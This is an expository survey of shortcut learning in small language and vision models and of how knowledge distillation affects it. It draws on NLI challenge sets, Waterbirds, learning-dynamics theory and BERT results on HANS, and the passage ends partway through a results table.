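# Shortcut learning in small task-specific language and vision models, and what distillation does to it

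## What shortcuts are and how reliance on them is measured

Shortcut learning is a common fault in which a machine-learning model learns a rule that gives the right answers on its training data for a reason that does not hold elsewhere. A language model trained to predict whether one sentence follows from another may predict that "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies "The doctor paid the actor", because every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019, *Right for the Wrong Reasons*). An image classifier trained to classify birds as waterbirds or landbirds may label a duck on grass a landbird, because nearly all the birds on land in its training pictures were landbirds (Lee and Lee, 2023, *Debiased Distillation by Transplanting the Last Layer*).

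Shortcut learning is particularly relevant to small models. Developers often train a small model for a single task (a small task model) instead of using a large general model, which learns from broad data and serves many tasks. The small model costs less to run, answers faster and can fit on a device with little computing power. Developers often train it to imitate a larger model, which is called distillation. Do small task models rely on shortcuts more than large general ones, and does distillation reduce or increase that reliance? Published answers to the second question often seem to contradict each other, partly because researchers compare the distilled model with different baselines.

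### Terms

A label is the right answer attached to an example, such as "waterbird". The intended feature is the one that determines the label, in this case the bird itself. A spurious correlation is a statistical link between the label and a feature that does not determine it, such as the water behind the bird. A shortcut is a decision rule that predicts the label in the training data but fails where that correlation is absent or reversed. A counterexample is an example on which the shortcut gives the wrong label, such as a duck on grass.

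A shortcut is a property of a trained model, not of its data. A dataset can contain a strong spurious correlation that a given model does not use, so finding the correlation does not by itself show that the model relies on it.

Which rule counts as "intended" is also a human judgement. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, illustrated this with a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: classifying by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The pictures alone therefore could not show that shape was the intended rule. People expect the network to use shape, but it learned location, and its accuracy fell to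 that of random guessing when the researchers moved the objects around.

### Why an ordinary test misses a shortcut

The usual way to test a model is to split one collection of data at random, train on one part and test on the other. The two parts then follow the same distribution, which Du, He and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, write as

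$$P_{\text{train}}(X,Y) = P_{\text{test}}(X,Y),$$

where X is the input and Y the label. Whatever spurious correlation helped in training therefore helps just as much in the test. New star and moon pictures with the same layout reward the location rule with a perfect score. This also separates a shortcut from ordinary overfitting, in which a model fits accidents of its training examples and already fails on fresh examples from the same source. A shortcut passes that test and breaks only when the source changes.

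However, if the data contain some counterexamples, a random test set contains them too, and a researcher who knows what to look for can score them separately. Average accuracy still hides the shortcut, because a model with 95% accuracy may make its errors at random or make all of them on ducks standing on grass.

Ordinary training has the same blind spot. Under empirical risk minimisation (ERM), its formal name, the training procedure looks for the parameters θ that make the average error, or loss ℓ, over the n training examples as small as possible:

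$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

A rule that is right for 95% of the training examples removes most of the training error, so the training signal for learning anything better comes from the remaining 5%.

### How the problem came to light

Geirhos and colleagues trace the idea of shortcut learning through earlier names such as "dataset bias" and the "Clever Hans effect". The latter is named after a horse that seemed to perform simple intellectual tasks but was responding to involuntary cues from its handler. They also describe laboratory rats that appeared to distinguish colours in a maze but were smelling the paint.

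For language models, the decisive evidence came in 2018 from work on natural language inference (NLI). In this task, a model must decide whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). To build large datasets, researchers had paid crowd workers to write one hypothesis of each kind for each premise. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premise, a classifier should do little better than always choosing the most common label, which would have scored 34% to 35%. Theirs labelled 67% of the test pairs correctly on SNLI, the older of the two main datasets, and about 53% on MNLI, its more varied successor.

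The workers had left clues, which the paper calls annotation artifacts. They tended to write contradictions using "no", "never", "nobody" or "nothing", and entailments by replacing a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". Some of these clues may come from the instructions, whose sample entailment mentioned animals outdoors.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, independently found the same thing across a wider range of datasets. Their hypothesis-only model beat a baseline that always predicts the most common label on six of ten NLI datasets, scoring 55.5% against 35.5% on MNLI. They cautioned that some of this success could reflect real background knowledge, since a hypothesis can be implausible whatever the premise.

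A hypothesis-only score shows that a dataset contains a shortcut, but not whether full models use it. To test that, Gururangan and colleagues split the test sets into pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier got right ("easy") and pairs that it got wrong ("hard"). Three leading models of the time, all given both sentences, scored 92% to 93% on the easy part of SNLI and 69% to 73% on the hard part. This gap is consistent with reliance on the shortcut, though some hard pairs may be harder for other reasons.

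Two years later Geirhos and colleagues grouped this and similar findings from vision, medicine and game playing under the name "shortcut learning". One example was a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there. The models in these studies are long out of date, but the datasets remain in use. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) also reports high hypothesis-only accuracy on inference data written by language models, so the artifacts are not limited to data written by humans.

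### The standard tasks

Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference (MNLI) has about 393,000 training pairs, with premises from sources that include fiction, letters and telephone speech. After training a model on MNLI, researchers can look for shortcuts either by splitting the MNLI test pairs according to whether the hypothesis contains a negation word, or by using a challenge set, a separate test set built so that a model using a particular shortcut gets the answers wrong.

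The best-known challenge set for MNLI is HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), by McCoy and colleagues. It has 30,000 sentence pairs, generated from templates, and targets three related shortcuts. The broadest, lexical overlap, is to answer "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. A narrower version requires the words to appear as an unbroken string, so it wrongly predicts that "The doctor near the actor danced" entails "The actor danced". The narrowest also requires the string to be a complete grammatical unit in the premise, so it wrongly predicts that "If the artist slept, the actor ran" entails "The artist slept". The targeted shortcut gives the right answer in half the pairs.

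MNLI's training data favors the overlap rule. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that support the rule and 261 that contradict it. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model can classify them correctly with a second shortcut. When the researchers added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, about 8% of its original size, most of the models they tested did very well on HANS, which suggests that the original training data was a large part of the problem.

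Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) made the Waterbirds image dataset in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of land or water. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird appears on its matching background. The two labels (waterbird and landbird) and two backgrounds make four groups.

The same researchers turned CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, into a shortcut test by using hair colour (blond or not) as the label and gender as the spurious feature. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. The correlation occurs in real photographs, and it is much more useful for predicting men's hair colour than women's. By the group counts in *ExMap* (2024), 98% of the men in the training set are not blond, but only 24% of the women are blond, so guessing that a woman is blond would usually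 be wrong. Blond hair is also rare overall, so a model may do poorly on blond men because of that rarity as well as the shortcut. The natural check is to compare its results on blond men with those on blond women, who share the label but not the spurious feature.

### The measures

All the usual measures start from accuracy, the share of examples in a set D for which the model's answer f(x) equals the label y:

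$$A(D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \mathbf{1}[f(x)=y].$$

The symbol **1** counts 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Ordinary accuracy is A on a test set from the same source as the training data, and challenge-set accuracy is A on a challenge set. The gap is the difference between them:

$$\text{gap} = A(D_{\text{ordinary}}) - A(D_{\text{challenge}}).$$

For datasets with groups, let D(y,a) contain the test examples with label y and spurious feature a. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any of these groups:

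$$A_{\text{worst}} = \min_{(y,a)} A(D_{y,a}).$$

*ExMap* lists counts for Waterbirds that can serve as an example. Suppose a model ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" for a water background and "landbird" for a land background.

| Group | Training images | Answer of the background rule | Accuracy of the rule | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | landbird | 100% | 2,255 |
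| Landbirds on water | 184 | waterbird | 0% | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | landbird | 0% | 642 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | waterbird | 100% | 642 |

The rule is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, which is 95.0%. It is wrong on every one of the other 240, so its accuracy is 0% on two of the four groups and its worst-group accuracy is 0%. (Lee and Lee print the same four counts with the labels exchanged. According to Sagawa and colleagues, who built the dataset, the group of 56 is waterbirds on land.)

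On the test set, where each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, the same rule scores exactly 50%. Average accuracies are hard to compare across papers because they are not all calculated the same way. Sagawa and colleagues weight the test groups by their share of the training data, which would bring the background rule back to 95%. Others weight every test image equally. Lee and Lee report an average of 75.0% for an ordinarily trained small model, which becomes 95.1% when its four group accuracies are weighted by the training counts. Worst-group accuracy does not depend on this choice, which is one good reason to prefer it.

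Worst-group accuracy is noisy, however, because the worst group is usually small. CelebA's test set has 180 blond men, and at an accuracy near 50%, chance alone gives a standard error of almost four percentage points. Differences of two or three points on that group mean little unless they recur over several training runs.

HANS scores also need care, because a score of 50% in one paper and 5% in another can reflect much the same behaviour. A model that always answers "entailment" gets 100% on half of HANS and 0% on the other half, or 50% overall, which is also what guessing would get. Some papers report accuracy on the counterexamples alone, as McCoy and colleagues did when they found scores under 10% in most cases. Others, such as *Generalization in NLI* (Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers, 2021), report the mean over the two labels, so a model that relies completely on the shortcut scores 50%.

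Not every point lost on a challenge set comes from a shortcut. Crowd workers scored 76% on a sample of HANS, against 92% on MNLI in an earlier study, so the HANS sentences are harder for people too. But the workers did about equally well whether the right answer was "entailment" or not (75% and 77%), whereas the models were nearly perfect on one half and failed on the other. This gap between the two halves is better evidence of a shortcut than the drop in overall accuracy.

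The gap between ordinary and challenge accuracy is the most misleading measure when models differ in size. It is informative only alongside the two accuracies. For example, if a large model has 90% ordinary and 65% challenge accuracy, and a small one has 70% and 55%, the small model has the smaller gap (15 points against 25) but is worse on both tests. A model that guesses at random on two balanced two-label tests has no gap, because its expected accuracy is 50% on both.

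### Distillation

In distillation a small model, the student, learns to imitate a teacher, which is usually larger. The student may copy the teacher's outputs, its internal features or its written answers. The standard version, from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, uses the outputs. A classifier computes a raw score z for each class and converts the scores into probabilities:

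$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

T is called the temperature. At the normal setting, T = 1, a confident teacher gives nearly all the probability to one class. A higher temperature softens the outputs by spreading the probability more evenly. If a teacher's score for "waterbird" is 4 higher than its score for "landbird", the probabilities are 98% and 2% at T = 1, but 73% and 27% at T = 4. With many classes, the softened outputs contain much information about which wrong classes are close to the right one. For example, Hinton and colleagues point out that a BMW is much more likely to be mistaken for a garbage truck than for a carrot. Waterbirds has only two classes, so the outputs contain only the teacher's choice and its confidence.

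The student then minimises a weighted sum of two errors:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{label}} + \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(p_{\text{teacher}}^{(T)} \,\|\, p_{\text{student}}^{(T)}\right).$$

The first term is the ordinary error on the dataset's labels. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's softened probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero when they match. Setting α = 0 gives ordinary training without the teacher, while at α = 1 the student learns only from the teacher's outputs on the dataset's examples. Softening shrinks the second term's influence on the student by a factor of about T², so Hinton and colleagues multiply that term by T² to keep the two terms balanced when the temperature changes.

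A student can learn a shortcut from the labels or from the teacher's outputs. In Waterbirds, the background predicts the correct label on 95% of the training images. Training on the teacher's outputs encourages the student to follow whatever rule the teacher uses, so it matters whether the teacher was trained ordinarily or is a debiased teacher, one trained with a method meant to stop it using a known or suspected shortcut.

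### Better or worse than what?

When a paper reports that distillation "amplifies" or "reduces" a shortcut, it may be comparing the student with its teacher or with a label-only baseline, a same-sized model trained on the dataset's labels without a teacher. The comparison with the teacher measures how much robustness an engineer loses by replacing the large model with the small one, but the student may do worse only because it is smaller. Only the comparison with the label-only baseline isolates the effect of distillation, because it keeps model size fixed.

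The two can easily point in opposite directions. In an early experiment by Hinton and colleagues on handwritten digits, the teacher made 67 errors on the test set, the distilled student 74, and the same small network without a teacher 146. The student was slightly worse than its teacher and about twice as good as its label-only baseline. (The baseline also had no regularisation, the usual safeguards against overfitting, so a better-trained one might have narrowed the difference.)

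Whether distillation appears to increase or reduce shortcut reliance also depends on the comparison model. In one of Lee and Lee's Waterbirds experiments, worst-group accuracy was 90.8% for a debiased teacher, 67.9% for the student distilled from it with α = 0.5, and 33.8% for a baseline trained only on labels. The student relies on the background far more than the teacher does, but distillation doubled worst-group accuracy relative to the baseline.

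Lee and Lee also include a small model trained with a debiasing method but no teacher, which reached 81.1%. This model had the advantage of training with background annotations, which the distilled student did not get. Even so, a student can beat its label-only baseline by a wide margin and still be a poor choice for someone who has those annotations and could debias the small model directly.

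## What theory predicts about model size and distillation

Ordinary training starts with a model that has no useful rule and changes its parameters in many small steps, each in the direction that reduces the average error fastest. This procedure, called gradient descent, quickly picks up features that are prominent in the input and agree with the label on most examples. Shortcuts often have both properties, which is a reason to expect models to learn them early in training. The mathematics of gradient descent also leads to a prediction about distillation, but it is much less informative about model size.

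### Why strong features come first

In a simple example, a model receives two numbers for each picture. The bird number is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, so it always equals the label. The background number is +2 for water and −2 for land. It is larger because the background fills more of the picture, and its sign matches the label on 95% of the training pictures. The model multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and answers "waterbird" if the sum is positive. A weight of 1 on the bird number and 0 on the background number would classify every picture correctly.

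Training starts with both weights at zero. With squared error, the first step changes each weight in proportion to the average product of its number and the label, which is 1 for the bird and 2 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 1.8 for the background. After that step, the sum for a duck on water is proportional to 1 × 1 + 1.8 × 2 = 4.6, so the model correctly classifies it as a waterbird. The sum for a duck on grass is proportional to 1 × 1 − 1.8 × 2 = −2.6, so the model classifies it as a landbird. The background alone now determines the model's answer, although the model could represent the correct rule just as easily.

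Further training corrects this, but slowly. For linear regression, in which the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, an exact formula gives the speed. It uses the eigendirections of the data, which are combinations of input features that do not correlate with one another across the training set. Each has an eigenvalue L, which is larger the more the inputs vary along that direction. The remaining error along a direction shrinks at a rate proportional to L, so by training time t the model has learned the fraction

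$$1 - e^{-Lt}$$

of what it would eventually learn there. The formula assumes that the weights start at zero and that the steps are so small that training is continuous, which is called gradient flow.

In the bird example, the strong direction has an eigenvalue of 4.84 and consists mostly of the background, with some of the bird mixed in because the two usually agree. The weak direction has an eigenvalue of 0.16 and mainly reflects disagreement between bird and background. The model has learned 96% of the strong direction by t = 0.66, but it labels ducks on grass correctly only after t = 2.9. Stopping training between those times produces a model that relies on the background.

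### Shortcuts and the neural tangent kernel

A neural network's output is not a simple weighted sum of its inputs, so the eigendirections of the data do not settle what it learns first. Theorists use the neural tangent kernel (NTK) instead. For two examples x and x′ it is

$$K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x'),$$

where f is the network's output and θ its parameters. The kernel measures how much a small training step on one example changes the output on the other. Its eigenfunctions are patterns of outputs across the data, and the network learns the patterns with large eigenvalues first. In an infinitely wide network the kernel stays constant during training, so with squared error the formula above holds with the kernel's eigenvalues in place of L.

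Shortcuts tend to lie in the top eigenfunctions, those with the largest eigenvalues, according to Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*. They modelled the training data as clusters, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land, each with a normal distribution around its centre, and analysed a linear network. If the cluster centres are at right angles to one another and all clusters have the same spread σ, the eigenvalue for the direction of cluster k is

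$$\lambda_k = \sigma^2 + \pi_k \lVert\mu_k\rVert^2,$$

where π is the cluster's share of the data and μ its centre. Large clusters therefore have large eigenvalues. Suppose that a cluster of ordinary examples holds 47.5% of the data and a cluster of counterexamples 2.5%, with a spread of 1 and centres at distance 2 from the origin. Their eigenvalues are then 2.9 and 1.1, and the network learns the direction of the ordinary examples faster.

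Speed alone would matter little if developers always trained to the end. However, Lim and colleagues also calculated the weight that the fully trained linear network gives to each cluster's direction. Its size is

$$w_k = \frac{\pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert}{\sigma^2+\pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2}.$$

With the same numbers, the weights are 0.33 for the large cluster and 0.045 for the small one, a ratio of about seven. With no spread within clusters, both would be 0.5, whatever their shares. So the preference for the large cluster remains after complete training because the examples within a cluster vary, and giving more weight to the common case minimises average error. A strong penalty on large outputs did not remove the preference in this linear setting, although earlier work had attributed it to the usual classification loss, which tends to keep increasing the model's confidence.

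The researchers then tested a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and CelebA. Using 500 training images, they measured how closely the shortcut labels and the correct labels aligned with the top eigenfunctions of the network's kernel. The shortcut labels aligned more closely. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the researchers chose the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's own test predictions, so the labels partly described what the network had already learned. A cleaner test used handwritten digits with a patch in the corner as the shortcut. When the researchers enlarged the patch from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels, its alignment with the top eigenfunctions rose.

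### Competition between a shortcut and the intended feature

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved that in one setting, a network that learns a shortcut first does not then learn the intended feature at its usual pace. If it did, the shortcut would do limited harm. Each example has d inputs, all either +1 or −1. The label is +1 when the first two inputs differ and −1 when they match, which is the exclusive-or function (XOR). Neither of these inputs predicts the label alone, so the network has to combine them. The third input is the spurious feature, which equals the label except in a share λ of the examples, the counterexamples. The remaining inputs are noise.

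The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which output zero when their input is negative, and it trains by gradient descent on fresh batches of examples. Early on, its weights for the shortcut and for XOR both grow exponentially, but the shortcut has a head start that increases roughly with the square root of d. Soon nearly all the network's answers follow the third input.

Suppression begins after that. In classification, an example stops contributing to learning once the network labels it correctly and confidently. The shortcut lets the network do this for all the ordinary examples, which could otherwise have helped teach it XOR. Only the counterexamples still contribute much to learning, and there are too few of them to teach XOR. LaBonte and Muthukumar showed that the growth of the XOR weights becomes exponentially small as the network's confidence in the shortcut rises. As d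 increases, accuracy tends to 100% on ordinary examples and to 0% on counterexamples. This happens even when the network has about as much data as it would need to learn XOR without the shortcut.

The proof requires the share of counterexamples to shrink towards zero faster than 1/log d. Waterbirds does not meet this condition because its share is fixed at 5%. In simulations with 100 inputs and ten neurons, the network eventually learned XOR when counterexamples were common enough, but it also kept the shortcut, with some neurons handling XOR while others still followed the third input.

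A simplified calculation for a single neuron indicates how much the share matters. After the shortcut has settled, the XOR weight grows at the rate

$$R(\lambda)=2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}.$$

This is 0.09 when 1% of the examples are counterexamples and 0.28 when 5% are, so the intended feature grows about three times as fast at 5%. The calculation ignores interactions between neurons, and the researchers leave a full proof for fixed shares of counterexamples to later work.

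### Does limited capacity add to the problem?

Neither analysis compares small models with large ones. The eigenvalue result of Lim and colleagues assumes an infinitely wide network, so it explains why shortcuts come first even when capacity is unlimited. The XOR theorem holds for any number of neurons between a power of log d and a power of d, so adding neurons within that range does not lead the network to learn the intended feature.

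XOR does illustrate how capacity could matter. LaBonte and Muthukumar note that the smallest optimal network for the XOR rule has four neurons. XOR gives the same label to an input and its mirror image, in which every sign is reversed, but a ReLU neuron of this kind responds to at most one of the two, so the network needs two neurons for each label. The shortcut needs only two neurons in total, one for each sign of the third input. A network with two or three neurons can therefore use the shortcut but cannot represent the intended rule.

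Small task models with millions of parameters are probably not near such a limit on the standard tasks. In Lee and Lee's Waterbirds experiments, a debiasing method more than doubled the small model's worst-group accuracy without a teacher. The model evidently had the capacity for a much better rule that ordinary training had not found.

Limited capacity could still contribute indirectly. A small model may start with poorer pretrained features that represent the bird weakly and the background strongly, and the learning-speed argument would then predict more reliance on the background. However, none of these theorems shows that small models have such features. Greater capacity can also hurt, since a large model can memorise the few counterexamples instead of learning from them, and overparameterised models sometimes do worse on rare groups. The theory therefore gives much stronger support to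 the claim that ordinary training favours shortcuts at any model size than to the claim that small models favour them more.

### How distillation can strengthen the preference

The learning-speed formula gives a more definite prediction for distillation. Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023), in *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, analysed a linear teacher that trains on the labels and stops at time T. A student of the same form then trains on the teacher's outputs for the same examples, for a time s. The teacher has learned only the fraction 1 − exp(−LT) along each direction, and the student learns a fraction of that:

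$$\left(1-e^{-Ls}\right)\left(1-e^{-LT}\right).$$

Both factors are close to 1 for a strong direction, so their product is too, but for a weak direction both are well below 1 and their product is smaller than either.

Suppose the shortcut lies along a direction with eigenvalue 4, the intended feature along one with eigenvalue 0.5, and the teacher stops at T = 1. The table gives the fraction of the shortcut and of the intended feature that each model has learned.

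| Model | Training time | Shortcut | Intended feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on labels | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.33 |
| Teacher | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.39 |
| Student | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.15 |
| Student, trained to the end | unlimited | 0.98 | 0.39 |
| Trained on labels to the end | unlimited | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The model trained on labels for a time of 0.80 and the student trained for 0.95 have learned the shortcut equally well, but the student has learned less than half as much of the intended feature. The label-trained model is the label-only baseline and also an earlier stage of the teacher, because teacher and student have the same form.

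Nagarajan and colleagues proved that this always happens. Whenever a student and a label-trained model have learned the same fraction along a stronger direction, the student has learned strictly less along any weaker one. The proof is short. Let L₁ be the larger eigenvalue, L₂ the smaller one and κ = L₂/L₁, and write a = exp(−L₁s) and b = exp(−L₁T). The label-trained model's lead along the weaker direction is then

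$$a^\kappa + b^\kappa - (ab)^\kappa - (a+b-ab)^\kappa.$$

The numbers a and b have the same sum as ab and a + b − ab, but they are closer together. Because κ is below 1, u^κ flattens as u grows, so a^κ + b^κ is larger than (ab)^κ + (a + b − ab)^κ, and the lead is positive.

In the earlier bird example, a teacher trained until T = 4 classifies ducks on grass correctly, but because of this effect, a student trained on its outputs for the same length of time does not. The student needs to train until about T = 10 to get them right, while a model trained on the labels needs T = 2.9.

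The reason to treat the top direction as a shortcut comes from a separate paper by Lim and colleagues, because Nagarajan and colleagues did not study shortcuts. The theorem also requires the teacher and student to train on the same data. It concerns self-distillation, in which both have the same architecture, so it does not cover a small student with a large teacher.

The size of the effect depends on when training stops. If the teacher in the table trained until T = 3 instead of 1, a student with 0.96 of the shortcut would have 0.26 of the intended feature instead of 0.15. That is close to the label-trained model's 0.33. If the teacher trained to the end, the difference between the student and the label-trained model would vanish. The student in the theorem learns only from the teacher's outputs. Mixing in the dataset's labels, as many developers do, would weaken the effect.

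There is some evidence beyond linear regression. The researchers trained small neural networks on images, chose pairs of eigendirections at random and followed the first-layer weights along them. In almost all pairs, the weights approached their final value faster along the stronger direction than along the weaker one, and this difference was larger in the distilled student than in the teacher. They also found that students of the same size as their teachers often exaggerated the teachers' confidence. This pattern did not hold in four of the language experiments with students smaller than their teachers, the usual case for a small task model.

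The same mathematics predicts that distillation will help when the strong directions carry the intended feature. To test this, Nagarajan and colleagues gave wrong labels to 20% of the training images in CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 classes. Wrong labels follow no broad pattern, so a network fits them mainly through weak directions, and distillation should help it ignore them. A student with the same architecture as its teacher scored 72.7% on the test set, against 69.8% for the teacher. A smaller student scored 69.2%, against 64.9% for the same small network trained only on the labels.

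The prediction reverses when the teacher has not learned something important. A teacher that fitted all the CIFAR-100 training images improved a student of the same architecture, while a teacher that fitted only half of them made the student worse. The researchers suggest that the undertrained teacher had not learned some useful weaker directions, and that distillation further limited what the student learned along them. This resembles the shortcut case, although the experiment contained no known shortcut.

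### When the data cannot separate the two rules

Even a perfect teacher may fail to pass on its rule, because the student is trained on the teacher's answers only for the distillation data. If those data contain no counterexamples to the shortcut, the teacher's answers are consistent with both the shortcut and the intended feature.

Bird and background match in 4,555 Waterbirds training images and conflict in the other 240. Without those 240, a teacher that classifies by the bird and a student that classifies only by the background give the same correct labels. No amount of training on these labels can show which rule the teacher uses. This is the same identification problem as with the pictures of stars and moons. A label-only baseline has it too, so distillation does not create the problem, but a better teacher does not solve it either.

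The teacher's probabilities contain slightly more information than its answers. A sound teacher may be less confident when leaves hide part of the bird, and a student that looks only at the background cannot reproduce that variation. But learning to do so would reduce the distillation loss only slightly. Suppose the teacher gives "waterbird" a probability of 99% on half the waterbird pictures and 90% on the other half. A student that gives 94.5% whenever the background is water has already removed more than 95% of the loss it would have at 50%, which leaves less than 5% for gradient descent to remove by using the bird.

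Counterexamples solve the problem if the teacher labels them correctly. They need no human labels, so a developer with a reliable teacher could add unlabelled photographs of ducks on grass to the distillation data. If the teacher itself relied on the background, it would mislabel these photographs, and training on them would reinforce the shortcut.

### How a teacher's errors reach the student

A student that perfectly matches a faulty teacher's outputs also copies its faults, and more data may not help. In *Residual-as-Teacher*, Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026) proved this for problems they constructed in kernel ridge regression, a method that fits smooth functions and penalises complicated ones. Their teacher has a fixed penalty that makes its predictions too smooth. It trains on labelled data, then predicts answers for the student's unlabelled inputs, which may come from a different distribution.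 The error of a student that matches these predictions stays above a positive constant, no matter how many labelled examples the teacher has or how well the developer tunes the student's own penalty.

In their alternative, residual-as-teacher, the teacher learns to predict the student's errors, called residuals. The student first makes predictions on the labelled examples. The teacher is trained on the errors in those predictions, then estimates the errors on the student's unlabelled inputs. The student uses these estimates to correct itself, and the cycle repeats.

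The teacher from the table learns only 0.39 of any signal along the weak direction before it stops, so a student that matches its outputs to the end also has 0.39 of the intended feature. Under the alternative, the student has 0.39 after one round, leaving an error of 0.61. In each later round, the teacher recovers 0.39 of the remaining error, which brings the student to 0.63 and then 0.78. Yamamoto and Wainwright proved that, in the constructed problems, this method's error falls with more data at the best rate any method could achieve.

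They also compared the two kinds of student on a ten-class image task, with small neural networks as deliberately limited teachers. The students' images were blurred or pixelated versions of the kind the teachers had trained on. Plain matching gave slightly better predictions when the corruption was mild, and residual-as-teacher did better when it was severe. They did not compare either method with a student trained on labels alone.

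The method needs labelled data, and the developer must be able to retrain the teacher in every round, which rules out a large general model that the developer can only query. The proof concerns excessive smoothing, which is a different fault from a shortcut. If the labelled data contain no counterexamples, a student that uses the shortcut makes no errors on them, so the teacher has no residuals to learn from.

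### Weak teachers and strong students

In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) directly studied the errors of a shortcut-prone teacher, but the teacher was smaller than the student, the reverse of the usual arrangement. A weak pretrained model trains on a small labelled dataset, then labels a larger unlabelled one for a stronger pretrained student. Weak-to-strong generalisation occurs when the student becomes more accurate than its teacher.

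The outcome depends on the share of counterexamples in each dataset, which the paper calls the minority group. Call it η_ℓ in the teacher's labelled data and η_u in the student's unlabelled data. In the simplest case, the student has plenty of teacher-labelled examples, the two models represent the groups in unrelated ways, and the test data contain equal numbers of ordinary examples and counterexamples. The errors are then proportional to

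$$\text{teacher: } p+(0.5-\eta_\ell)^2 m, \qquad \text{student: } 1+(\eta_u-\eta_\ell)^2 m.$$

Here m measures how far apart the two groups lie in the teacher's features, and p is one plus the number of dimensions in which those features represent the group. Since p is at least 2, the student always does better when the two shares are equal. When the shares differ, the student's error grows with the square of the difference.

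For example, let p = 2, m = 20 and η_ℓ = 0.4. The teacher's error is then 2.2. If 40% of the student's data are also counterexamples, the student's error is 1.0, less than half the teacher's. If only 10% are counterexamples, the student's error is 2.8, which is worse than the teacher's no matter how many examples the teacher labels.

The analysis concerns regression and assumes that both models have features good enough to represent the correct rule. It also assumes that the stronger model separates the intended feature from the group better than the weaker one. Because the analysis assumes this advantage, its result is not evidence that larger models rely less on shortcuts.

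Experiments with pairs of pretrained vision models, on Waterbirds and three other image datasets, followed the predicted pattern. The researchers trained only the final layer of each model, on top of fixed pretrained features. When the teacher had trained on balanced data, adding counterexamples to the student's data increased the student's advantage over the teacher. When the teacher had trained on the original, unbalanced data, a student whose data had the same imbalance still beat it on average, but the advantage shrank as the student's data became more balanced. This is probably because the teacher mislabels many counterexamples, so adding them gives the student more wrong labels to learn from. All these experiments compared the student with its weaker teacher, so they don't show whether the student does better than it would with the dataset's own labels.

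Liu and colleagues also tested a remedy for mismatched datasets. After the usual training, they retrained the student on the examples it was most confident about, using a loss less sensitive to wrong labels. Compared with the usual training, this raised average worst-group accuracy by a relative 21% on Waterbirds and by 4% and 8% on two of the other datasets. The method doesn't need annotations identifying the counterexamples. When the teacher was the biased one, the method worked partly by discarding counterexamples, which is the opposite of what a developer with a sound teacher should do.

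## Language models of different sizes on challenge sets

The theorems do not settle whether small models rely on shortcuts more than large ones, so the answer has to come from experiments. In the most direct experiments on language, researchers train models of several sizes on the inference dataset MNLI and test them on HANS, where the word-overlap shortcut gives the right answer for only half the pairs. Most of these models are versions of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Developers fine-tune a pretrained BERT, which means they train it further on the labels of one task. BERT is several generations old, but researchers still use it as a standard example of a small task model.

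### From 4 million to 355 million parameters

Bhargava and colleagues fine-tuned six sizes of BERT on MNLI, along with two sizes each of RoBERTa and ALBERT. RoBERTa has the same design as BERT but was pretrained on about ten times as much text. ALBERT reuses one set of parameters in all its layers. They trained each model with two programs, the widely used Hugging Face trainer and one of their own, and averaged the results of at least three runs.

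| Model | Parameters | MNLI, Hugging Face | HANS, Hugging Face | MNLI, own program | HANS, own program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 4.4M | 64.5% | 50.0% | 67.4% | 50.0% |
| BERT-mini | 11.3M | 72.3% | 51.0% | 76.3% | 52.3% |
| BERT-small | 29.1M | 76.5% | 50.4% | 78.4% | 51.1% |
| BERT-medium | 41.7M | 79.6% | 51.0% | 80.0% | 52.0% |
| BERT-base | 110M | 83.7% | 54.0% | 84.0% | 69.0% |
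| BERT-large | 340M | 85.9% | 72.0% | 86.5% | 77.8% |
| ALBERT-base | 11M | 83.1% | 66.6% | 84.2% | 69.2% |
| ALBERT-large | 17M | 85.1% | 70.6% | 85.5% | 70.5% |
| RoBERTa-base | 125M | 87.5% | 73.1% | 87.5% | 77.7% |
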